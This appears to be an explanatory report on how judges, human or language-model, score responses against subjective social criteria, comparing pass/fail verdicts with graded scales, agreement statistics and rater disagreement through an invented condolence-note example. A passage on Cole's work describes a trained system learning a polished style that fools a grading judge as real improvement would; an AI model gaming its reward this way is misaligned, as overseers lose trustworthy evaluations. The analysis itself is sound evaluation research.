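# Pass/fail verdicts and finer-grained signals for judging responses against subjective, socially situated criteria

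## What a judge is asked to decide when a criterion depends on social context

A pass/fail verdict records only whether a response meets a criterion. Other formats keep more detail. A judge can grade the response from 1 to 5, compare it with another response, mark it line by line against a written list, or join a panel whose votes are counted. The choice of format matters most when the criterion is social, such as whether a letter suits its recipient, because that kind of fit comes in degrees and sensible people disagree about it.

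Here, a *judge* may be a person or a language model, an *item* is one response together with its prompt and setting, and a *criterion* is the quality the judge must assess. Language models now do much of this judging. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper critical of the practice, distinguishes between using them to measure a model's performance, to improve a model during training, and to produce or label data. In the paper's general description of the task, the judge receives an item, a criterion, a type of comparison (one response alone, two side by side, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, and may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

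### Criteria with and without a checkable answer

Appropriateness is a socially situated criterion, which means that applying it correctly depends on the speaker, the listener, the time and the community. A judge can't decide whether a message is appropriate without knowing who is writing to whom, and even then two careful readers may disagree without either being mistaken. In contrast, anyone can tell whether a message gives the date of a meeting by reading it, and if two judges disagree, one of them has misread it.

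For *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023), Jurgens, Seth and colleagues collected 12,236 judgements of short messages across 49 relationships. Annotators first decided whether someone in a given relationship would plausibly say the message, and then whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. "You're so grown up now!" was fine from a grandparent but inappropriate from an employee to a boss. The researchers then trained a classifier on these judgements, ran it over a large body of conversations, and estimated that about 19% of appropriate messages could seem inappropriate in some other relationship. This estimate is rough because the best classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.70 out of 1.

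Closeness also affects which reactions people expect, so the same rebuke can be ordinary from a sister and startling from a passer-by. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how observers would respond to everyday breaches of a norm. Direct confrontation made up 35% of the expected responses from family and close friends, but only 8% of those from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22% for family and close friends and 60% for strangers.

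Culture and period matter too, though the evidence on culture is thin. In *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026), nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers ranked three drafted replies in each of ten matched workplace and academic scenarios. The two groups put the same kind of reply first in five of the ten. Random choices would match in three or four, so this is weak evidence of shared taste. Some of the divergence may come from wording, because each group read the replies in its own language. Period matters in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of historical writing that requires answers to match the style of a given decade.

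Zhong and Hachisuka also point out that no one can infer from general knowledge of a culture whether this recipient has already heard the news, whether the audience is private or whether a deadline can move. If the item leaves out such facts, the judge has to guess them, and two judges who guess differently will appear to disagree about the response when they actually disagree about the setting.

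### A running example

In this invented case, a user has recently joined a company and has spoken to the manager, Helen Marsh, perhaps twice. Marsh's father has died, and the user asks an assistant to draft a condolence note. There are four candidate drafts.

- **A**, brief and formal: "Dear Ms Marsh, I was very sorry to hear of your father's death. Please accept my condolences."
- **B**, warm and slightly too familiar: "Dear Helen, I'm so sorry about your dad. I've been thinking of you all week, and I'm here if you ever want to talk."
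- **C**, more familiar, with a mild joke: "Helen, I'm gutted for you. Your dad sounded like a legend, and at least he never had to sit through our Monday meeting. Big hug."
- **D**, formal, with a work request at the end: "Dear Ms Marsh, please accept my condolences on the loss of your father. When you have a moment, could you also approve my leave for June?"

A judge giving pass/fail verdicts might pass A and B and fail C and D. On a 1–5 scale, the same judge might give A a 5, B a 4, and both C and D a 2. In a pairwise choice between A and B, the judge would pick A, but that wouldn't show whether either is good enough to send. A rubric, a written list of criteria with a rule for scoring each, might show that C fails on tone while D fails only on keeping to the occasion. On a panel of ten people, all ten might accept A, six might accept B, two might accept C, and one might accept D.

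The pass/fail verdict is enough if the user only wants to know which notes are safe to send. But it gives A and B the same mark, even though B is close to the cutpoint, the point on an unobserved scale of fit where a fail becomes a pass.

### The gold label

To test a judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item and merge them into a single *gold label*, a procedure that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) describes and criticises. They then treat high agreement between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels as evidence that the judge works.

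The gold label for the date criterion is a matter of fact, while the label for note B comes from a six-to-four vote. Under majority rule, B receives the same "pass" that A received unanimously. The paper argues that many items may have no gold label when raters disagree on principle.

Correlating a model judge's scores with human ratings can also mislead, because the model and the humans may have answered somewhat different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how later work reused SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human scores. The original annotators had a definition of fluency and compared five summaries at a time on a 1–5 scale. Of three later papers that asked language models to judge fluency, one used the original definition with a confusing addition, one used a new definition and one gave none. The models judged summaries singly or in pairs, on scales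 that went as high as 100.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn concepts into numbers, distinguishes two kinds of error in a score. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same items agree, and random error lowers it. *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure, and systematic error lowers it. A judge that gives note B a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday is unreliable. A judge that gives top marks to any note containing the word "condolences" is reliable, but its scores are not valid, because it will approve D every time for containing that word, whatever the note's quality.

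Chehbouni and colleagues adopt a list of ways in which validity can hold or fail. Most early support for language-model judges was evidence of *convergent* validity, meaning that their scores correlated with existing human scores. A judge can meet that standard and still fail in other ways. If it responds to tone and ignores the leave request, it lacks *content* validity, because it misses part of what makes a condolence note fit. If its scores mostly follow how polished the prose is, it lacks *discriminant* validity, because the scores reflect a different quality.

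Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly stable but useless, so they measured both how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should make no difference and how often it changes after an edit that should. The material was scientific claims that might go beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. Across seven language-model judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

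Those rates are for scientific claims and may not hold for condolence notes. The design still applies, with one adjustment for a point Chen and colleagues make, that whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. Changing "Dear Ms Marsh" to "Hi Helen" should not affect a verdict on factual accuracy, but a judge assessing tone should take it into account.

Stable verdicts on tone are easy to get. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports judges whose verdicts on performance reviews showed 100% agreement on six of seven subjective criteria, including constructive tone. In a separate part of the study, a language model was prompted to convert instructions into yes/no checklists but to leave out "Write in a friendly and polite tone" as too subjective. A judge could be perfectly stable on such a criterion because it judges well or because it gives the same verdict regardless of the response.

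### Measuring agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the judges' pass rates would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

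Take 100 condolence notes and two judges.

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge 1 fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 notes, so observed agreement is 90%. Each judge passes 90% of the notes. If they did so without regard to content, both would pass a note 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means the judges achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. If they had both passed 45 notes, both failed 45 and split on the same ten, percent agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

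Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are, and a competent assistant may produce few of them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the extreme case in which one item in ten meets a criterion and a judge that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. They also warn that kappa does not distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. A judge that passes eight notes people would reject, and rejects two they would accept, gets the same kappa as a judge with those two numbers swapped. Only the full table of counts shows whether the judge is strict or lenient, which matters a great deal to someone about to send a note to a bereaved manager.

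On a 1–5 scale, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being as serious as one between 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* counts larger gaps more heavily. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend it, or another statistic that accounts for the order of the grades, for ratings of this kind.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of judges and allows for missing ratings. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In one round of the relationship study, two annotators working separately reached an alpha of 0.46 on appropriateness. They then reviewed their disagreements, found that many came from reading the same message differently, and revised their ratings, which raised alpha to 0.92. Jurgens and colleagues regard the higher number as the more reliable estimate. It shows that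 the two annotators could settle on a common reading, but it is weak evidence of how far two strangers would agree without talking.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numeric scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between judges or error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of it and ask researchers to state which one they used, since the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose one judge scores notes A to D as 5, 4, 2, 2 and another, who is one point harsher on every note, scores them 4, 3, 1, 1. An ICC for consistency ignores that constant difference and is 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement includes it and is about 0.82. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass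 correlation*, recommend computing both and treating a gap between them as a sign of bias.

Ratios of this kind are easy to misread because they depend partly on how varied the items are, as Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. The objection applies to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which explains a related reliability figure of 0.7 as 70% true difference in quality and 30% measurement error, and treats low values as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Using another coefficient, one for yes/no checklists, Zhu obtained 0.522 from a language model's verdicts on 180 short science answers and 0.523 from error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. By the same logic, a judge would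 get a high ICC on notes as different as A and C and a low one on forty near-copies of A.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

All these statistics can compare one language model with another or a language model with a person, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, made both comparisons on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three human raters and five model judges. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

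| Criterion | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The models reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality, which depends on constraints a reader can verify. They reached 58% on linguistic acceptability, even though they agreed with one another as much as people did. The paper also classes hallucination as subjective, which is debatable. The five judges include models as old as GPT-4, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

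In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used newer models. They took the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had an editing model rewrite them for clarity, without human ratings to guide it. On SummEval, agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Agreement with the human experts did not detectably change, with an estimated drop of 0.007 and a margin of error that included zero. On medical conversations and open-ended chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. At best, the clearer wording led the judges to read the rubric more uniformly, without bringing their reading detectably closer to the experts'.

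## How a single cutoff discards information

Statisticians often model a verdict as a score compared with a cutpoint. The judge forms an impression of how well an item fits, called the *latent score* because nobody observes it directly, and passes the item if that score is above the cutpoint. The model assumes only that the judge acts as though some items fit better than others and rejects those below a certain level of fit. The judge doesn't need to have a number in mind.

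Suppose one judge's latent scores for the four condolence notes are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B, −0.1 for C and −1.5 for D, with a cutpoint of 0. As before, A and B pass and C and D fail. The marks distinguish B from C, which are only 0.2 apart, but not A from B, which are 0.8 apart, or C from D, which are 1.4 apart.

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, illustrated the same problem with four people on a psychological scale split at its median. They criticized researchers who collect a detailed score and then discard most of its information. A judge asked only for pass or fail never reports a detailed score, so nobody can recover it later.

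A judge's reading of the same note also varies between occasions. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the judge passes A on 96% of readings, B on 58%, C on 42% and D on about one in 700. If the judge reads B and C once each, it will reverse their order about 18% of the time by passing C and failing B. But the chance of passing rises smoothly with the latent score, so the pass rate over many verdicts on the same note can recover some of the information about degree that a single verdict loses.

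Pass/fail verdicts can look steadier than grades on a scale even when the judge is equally unsteady in both formats. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's answers change when the prompt is reworded, points out that a judge can drift from a confident yes to a hesitant yes without changing the recorded answer. On a five-point scale, the same drift can cross a boundary and count as a changed grade.

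### Strict judges and weak responses

If latent scores follow a normal distribution, the pass rate depends on a single quantity:

pass rate = Φ((mean score − cutpoint) / standard deviation)

A strict judge and worse notes can produce the same pass rate. Suppose the quality of a set of notes is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0 and a strict judge sets the cutpoint at 0.5, 31% pass. If the notes are worse, with a mean of −0.5, and the cutpoint is 0, 31% also pass.

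Signal detection theory, which studies how an observer picks out a signal from noise, separates a judge's sensitivity from its criterion. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before rejecting something. This report calls it "strictness" because "criterion" could also mean the quality that the judge is assessing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check recommendations.

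To calculate them, an evaluator needs some notes already known to be suitable and some known to be unsuitable. With z converting a share into standard deviations on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of unsuitable notes rejected) − z(share of suitable notes rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of unsuitable notes rejected) + z(share of suitable notes rejected)]

A judge that rejects 84% of the unsuitable notes and 16% of the suitable ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another judge that rejects 98% of the unsuitable notes and 50% of the suitable ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1, meaning it rejects much more readily. On a batch with equal numbers of each kind, the first judge passes 50% of the notes and the second passes 26%, though they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart.

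For a social criterion, notes whose status is already known are hard to find. Six of ten panellists accepted Note B, so it doesn't clearly belong in either group.

Several grades give the evaluator more information than one cutoff, even when no such notes exist. Suppose a judge uses three grades, with cutpoints at −1 and 0, and the notes initially have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if the notes get worse by 0.5 or the judge gets stricter by 0.5.

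| Change | Bottom grade | Middle grade | Top grade (pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Notes get worse | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Judge raises the pass mark only | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Judge raises both cutpoints | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The pass rate falls to 31% in all three cases. If the judge has raised only the pass mark, the share of notes in the bottom grade stays at 16%, which shows that the notes have not changed. But if the judge has raised both cutpoints equally, the grades look the same as they would if the notes had got worse. To tell these two cases apart, the evaluator needs reference notes that stay the same from one batch to the next.

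Language-model judges differ in strictness, even when their accuracy is similar. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, scale and model on questions with known answers. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, but on one group of difficult items, some judges made only false-positive errors and others only false-negative ones, and more detailed prompts made judges stricter. On ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on average.

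Instructions can also be written to move the cutpoint. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged the same items as safe or unsafe under a strict rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes went from unsafe to safe, as intended. Ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones in every model. The latent-score model predicts this, because a small shift in the cutpoint is enough to change the verdict on items near it.

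A finer scale makes leniency easier to detect but doesn't remove it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how models grade university-level mathematical proofs, used six possible scores from 0 to 1 and also tried a strict pass/fail prompt. Judges that were too generous with partial credit also passed many proofs that human graders rejected.

### The cost in extra items

Even if the judge's strictness never changes, pass/fail verdicts carry less information than scores. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average fit of a system's notes, and the latent scores are normal with a known standard deviation of 1. The mean of n such scores has a variance of 1/n.

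From n verdicts, the evaluator sees only the share p that passed and has to work back to the mean. That share varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. It also responds only partly to changes in quality. If the mean rises by a small amount, the pass rate rises by that amount multiplied by h, the height of the normal curve at the cutpoint. Putting the two together gives:

variance of the estimated mean = p(1 − p) / (n × h²)

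When the cutpoint is at the mean, the pass rate p is 0.5 and the normal density h at the cutpoint is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The variance of the estimated mean is then π/(2n), or about 1.57/n. The verdicts keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the scores' information about the mean, so the evaluator needs about 157 verdicts to estimate it as precisely as with 100 scores. More information is lost as the cutpoint moves away from the mean.

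| Distance of cutpoint below the mean | Pass rate | Information kept | Verdicts that match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69% | 58% | 172 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 27% | 372 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 763 |

The bottom rows are the main concern with a capable assistant, because most of its notes will pass. Once nearly all of them do, the pass rate can't rise much further, even if the notes keep improving.

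With more than two grades, each grade contributes the square of the difference between the curve's heights at its two edges, divided by the share of items in that grade. Choosing the cutpoints to make the total as large as possible gives the best case for each number of grades:

| Grades | Best cutpoints, in standard deviations from the mean | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | −0.61, 0.61 | 81% |
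| 4 | −0.98, 0, 0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 1.24 | 92% |

Most of the gain comes from the third grade, which adds 17 percentage points, while the fifth adds only 4. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a short guide for medical researchers, likewise says the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, though the analysis becomes more complicated. In its example of using only two groups, a model of how patients with a liver disease would fare explained 31% more of the variation when a blood measurement was kept as a number than when it was split at the median.

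A cutoff also weakens correlations. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a note's fit predicts how comforted its recipient feels, scoring comfort in detail. Replacing the fit score with a verdict multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 (58% more) after a split at the mean. A split one standard deviation from the mean requires about 130% more cases than the original scores do.

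MacCallum and colleagues found a similar loss for a true correlation of 0.40 and a sample of 50. Splitting one variable lowered the chance of detecting the correlation from 84% to 63%, the same effect as discarding 18 of the 50 cases. Splitting both lowered it to 45%.

Evaluators split both variables whenever they compare a model's verdicts with a person's. Cohen estimated this loss by applying the 0.80 factor twice, but MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong. If both cutpoints are at the mean, the correct formula is:

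correlation between verdicts = 2 × arcsin(correlation between scores) / π

If a model's latent scores correlate at 0.80 with a person's, their verdicts will correlate at only 0.59. Cohen's kappa is also 0.59 when both pass rates are 50%. An evaluator who sees this kappa could easily conclude that the model and the person understand the criterion differently, when much of the shortfall comes from the cutoffs.

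In a simulation of 10,000 people by MacCallum and colleagues, splitting scores at the median made them less reliable. Reliability fell from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how the true score was defined. Some researchers defend splitting on the grounds that an unreliable score can still be trusted to show who is high and who is low, but the split kept the original measurement errors and added the error of treating everyone on the same side as equal.

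In a small trial, a cutoff can easily appear to strengthen a correlation. When MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a population with a correlation of 0.30, splitting one variable into two categories raised the sample correlation in 2,430 of them by chance. So if an evaluator tries both pass/fail and finer-grained scores on 50 notes and finds that pass/fail correlates better with some other measure, that is little evidence that pass/fail is the better format.

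Medical trials suggest that people underestimate how much information a cutoff discards. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet describes a study he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had more participants on average than those with numerical outcomes, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of trials studied different questions and some outcomes, such as death, really are binary.

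The percentages above assume that latent scores are normally distributed, although Cohen thought the multipliers would be only 1% to 15% higher in real data, and that only extreme departures from normality would make a split beneficial. The percentages also assume that a judge can report its impression on a finer scale without adding new errors. A judge that uses a 1–5 scale erratically will gain less than the table suggests, so 81%, 88% and 92% are upper limits.

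A cutoff discards information only when the quality being judged is continuous. MacCallum and colleagues accept a split where there is strong evidence of two distinct types, or where a large share of counts are zero, as with cigarettes smoked per day. Whether note D contains a work request is close to a yes/no question, so a binary answer loses little, but it loses more when the question is how well the note's tone suits a bereaved manager, which is a matter of degree.

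### Two systems with the same pass rate

The calculation of the mean also assumed that the evaluator knew how spread out the scores were. Without that knowledge, more verdicts may not help at all.

Two hypothetical systems write condolence notes. System P's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while System Q's have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cutoff of 0 lies half a standard deviation below each mean, so both systems pass 69.1% of the time.

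| Latent score | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 0 to 1 | 38.3% | 62.5% |
| −1 to 0 | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| Below −1 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Pass/fail verdicts, however many were collected, would show no difference between P and Q, yet P writes more than four times as many excellent notes as Q and about ten times as many terrible ones. Notes as bad as D, at −1.5 or below, make up 2.3% of P's output and about 0.02% of Q's. Someone who picks the best of several drafts might prefer P, while a company that sends the notes unread would be much safer with Q.

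A cutoff can also produce a difference between groups whose averages are identical. In a comment on van Zwet's post, Mathias describes two groups that both have a mean of 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 2. About 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below a cutoff of −0.5. Van Zwet replied that whether to call such a difference spurious is partly a matter of opinion. If notes below the cutoff offend people, the second group offends more often, and the evaluator should care about that. But the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the second group's notes are worse on average.

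### The stretch that no pass/fail panel can see

Moving every note in P halfway towards the cutpoint would give Q. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, analyses this kind of change for panels that judge several criteria at once. He focuses mainly on training, where a judge's grades are the reward that a model learns to increase. If a change in the model's behaviour doesn't affect the grades, training can't correct it.

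Halving the four notes' distances from 0 gives A 0.45, B 0.05, C −0.05 and D −0.75, and leaves all four verdicts unchanged. Cole calls this kind of rescaling a *stretch*, whether it moves scores towards the cutpoint or away from it.

Cole proves that if the scores on all of a panel's criteria are jointly Gaussian (the multi-dimensional version of a normal distribution), two sets of scores produce exactly the same pattern of verdicts if and only if one is a stretch of the other. The amount of stretch can differ for each criterion. Stretching only the tone scores, for example, doesn't change the pattern of which notes pass on both tone and formality. Adding another pass/fail criterion therefore brings in new information but also another stretch that can't be detected from the verdicts.

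A second cutpoint removes the problem. On a normal curve, the share of notes above a cutpoint determines how many standard deviations that cutpoint is from the mean. For system P, the cutpoints at 0 and 1 are 0.5 standard deviations below the mean and 0.5 above it. They are one standard deviation apart and one unit apart on the scale, so P's standard deviation is 1 and its mean is 0.5. For Q, the same cutpoints are 0.5 standard deviations below the mean and 1.5 above it. They are two standard deviations apart, so Q's standard deviation is 0.5 and its mean is 0.25.

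This argument applies to each criterion separately, so a panel with six three-grade criteria and one pass/fail criterion can still miss a stretch on the pass/fail one. Cole recommends grading each criterion as fully met, partially met or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Under his assumptions, a fourth grade removes no further stretch, but it can still make estimates more precise, as the earlier table shows.

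If the scores are not Gaussian, the guarantee is weaker. A third grade still fixes the scale at a second point, but score changes within a grade go undetected. If the bottom grade covers everything below −1, note D's score could fall from −1.5 to −3 without changing its grade.

Cole illustrated the theorem with a small language model trained on mathematics and college science problems. A larger model graded each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted his model of the scores to these grades, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, making 14 constructed stretches across the two subjects.

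When the grades were collapsed to pass/fail, none of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of verdicts at all. With three grades, turning the original distribution into the stretched one would require changing the combination of grades for between 2% and 11% of responses, depending on the stretch. A statistical test on the three-grade results, using 1,024 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

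The zeros follow directly from the theorem, so they are a check on it. The detection rates are a best case because the test was given both distributions in advance, which a real evaluator would not know. Cole constructed the stretches himself, so the experiment shows that three grades can expose such a change, but not how often training produces one.

A different part of the model failed on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Cole assumes that when a system really improves, one shared factor raises its scores on all the criteria, though by different amounts. On mathematics and science, this assumption predicted changes in grades during training better than assuming no change. On HealthBench it did worse, with an error of 0.142 in the shares of each grade, against 0.106 for assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks are varied enough for the criteria to improve separately.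 The same may well be true of condolence notes, since a system can learn to leave out work requests without getting better at judging familiarity. The argument about stretches still holds because it depends on Gaussian scores, not on a shared factor.

The shared factor also matters for a kind of change that no scale can reveal. If a system learns a polished, sympathetic style that impresses the judge on every criterion, in exactly the proportions that real improvement would, the grades look the same as if the notes had become better. Cole constructed two versions of a system whose predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points but that produced the same distribution across all 2,187 possible combinations of grades. Even continuous scores would not separate them. An evaluator would need outside evidence, such as what bereaved recipients thought of the notes. Cole searched his training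 data for natural examples of this kind of change and found none, though he says that doesn't rule them out.

Extra grades also have drawbacks. The argument for a second cutpoint holds only if both cutpoints stay fixed, but in Cole's data they drifted by more than sampling noise would explain. On one criterion, the judge used the middle grade only 7% of the time, which leaves little data for estimating where that grade begins and ends.

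### Collapsing a middle grade

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing the middle grade affects a ranking of judges. Six language models judged plans for using software tools, including which functions to call and in what order. The models gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, and the researchers measured how closely these grades matched the scores of a fixed computer program. The researchers then changed each 0.5 to a 0 or a 1 and measured the match again.

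| Judge | Match with three grades | Match after collapse | Share of 0.5 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first, and QwQ-32B fell from first to a tie for fourth. Verma and colleagues conclude that the 0.5 grade carries useful information about a judge's uncertainty, and recommend keeping it.

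However, the way they collapsed the grades explains much of the result. They turned each 0.5 into a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and into a 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, the judges that gave 0.5 most often, gained 11.9 and 13 percentage points, while the other four gained between 7 and 9. A real pass/fail judge couldn't get this advantage, because it would need the right answer to decide which way to round.

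Six judges are also too few to support a firm conclusion about rankings. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant in a standard test, and the top two judges started only 0.1 percentage points apart.

The judges' disagreements with one another are more informative. In the two pairs that Verma and colleagues examined closely, about 95% and 97% of disagreements involved at least one 0.5. In the pair that agreed least, the most common disagreement was a 1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a 0.5 from GPT-OSS-20B, which occurred in 18.2% of all their judgements. The two models may have seen similar flaws but applied different standards for full marks. If so, counting every 0.5 as a pass would hide most of that difference, while counting every 0.5 as a fail would turn it into a pass from one judge and a fail from the other. A fairer test of collapsing the scores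 to pass/fail would apply one of those rules to every judge without consulting the program's score, or ask the judges again for a plain pass or fail.

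## When more than one verdict is defensible: recording the spread of judgements

A finer scale recovers some of the detail that a cutoff discards, but it can't show why six of the ten panellists accepted note B and four rejected it. They may have had nearly the same impression of the note, with some just above the cutoff and others just below it, or they may disagree about how a new employee should write to a bereaved manager. To tell which, an evaluator has to keep the individual votes and find out the reasons for them.

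Judges disagree for three main reasons. The first is carelessness, as when a panellist skims the item, misses that the writer has met Helen Marsh only twice, and passes the note. The second is an unclear instruction or item. "Appropriate" may mean "unlikely to offend" to one panellist and "what a tactful person would send" to another, and the item may not say whether everyone in the office uses first names. The third is a difference in norms. Some people think colleagues can be less formal after a death, while others find it presumptuous for a newcomer to write "I'm here if you ever want to talk."

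The evaluator can discard careless votes and rewrite an ambiguous instruction, but can't correct a difference in norms without deciding whose norms count. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it *rating indeterminacy* when a judge could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is the published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

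Carelessness is easier to spot over many votes than in a single one. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people to judge the safety of 350 conversations with a chatbot, then removed 19 of the raters for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously quickly, and others had given every conversation the same label. A filter on labels alone could also remove a sincere rater who is very strict or very tolerant. The nearest equivalent in language models is inconsistency between runs, which Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured across several text-generation tasks.

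A majority label treats all three kinds of split as noise. Suppose that 30 people on a panel of 100 object to every note in a batch because they dislike first names at work, and the other 70 accept every note. The pass rate by majority vote is 100%, which hides the objections of nearly a third of the panel. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, warn that merging votes conceals informative disagreement and can discard a minority's beliefs.

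### Two panels with the same vote

Even if an evaluation keeps every vote, the way it asks the question can obscure what raters think. Most evaluations use *forced choice*, which requires a rater to select exactly one option even when several seem reasonable. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which is every option the rater considers reasonable.

Suppose two panels of 100 people judge note B. On the divided panel, 60 people firmly say "appropriate" and 40 firmly say "inappropriate". On the undecided panel, 20 people firmly say "appropriate", and the other 80 find both answers reasonable and pick "appropriate" half the time when forced to choose.

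| | Divided panel | Undecided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only "appropriate" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Only "inappropriate" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Forced-choice votes, appropriate to inappropriate | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| "Appropriate" is reasonable | 60 | 100 |
| "Inappropriate" is reasonable | 40 | 80 |

The forced-choice votes are identical, but twice as many people on the undecided panel think "inappropriate" is a reasonable answer.

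Which panel is more worrying depends on what the evaluator wants to prevent. A company that blocks any note that at least half of raters could reasonably call inappropriate would block the note on the undecided panel's judgement and allow it on the divided panel's. A company worried about firm objections would make the opposite decisions, because 40 people on the divided panel firmly object and nobody on the undecided panel does. Evaluators can apply either rule to response sets, but not to forced-choice votes.

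### How response sets become votes

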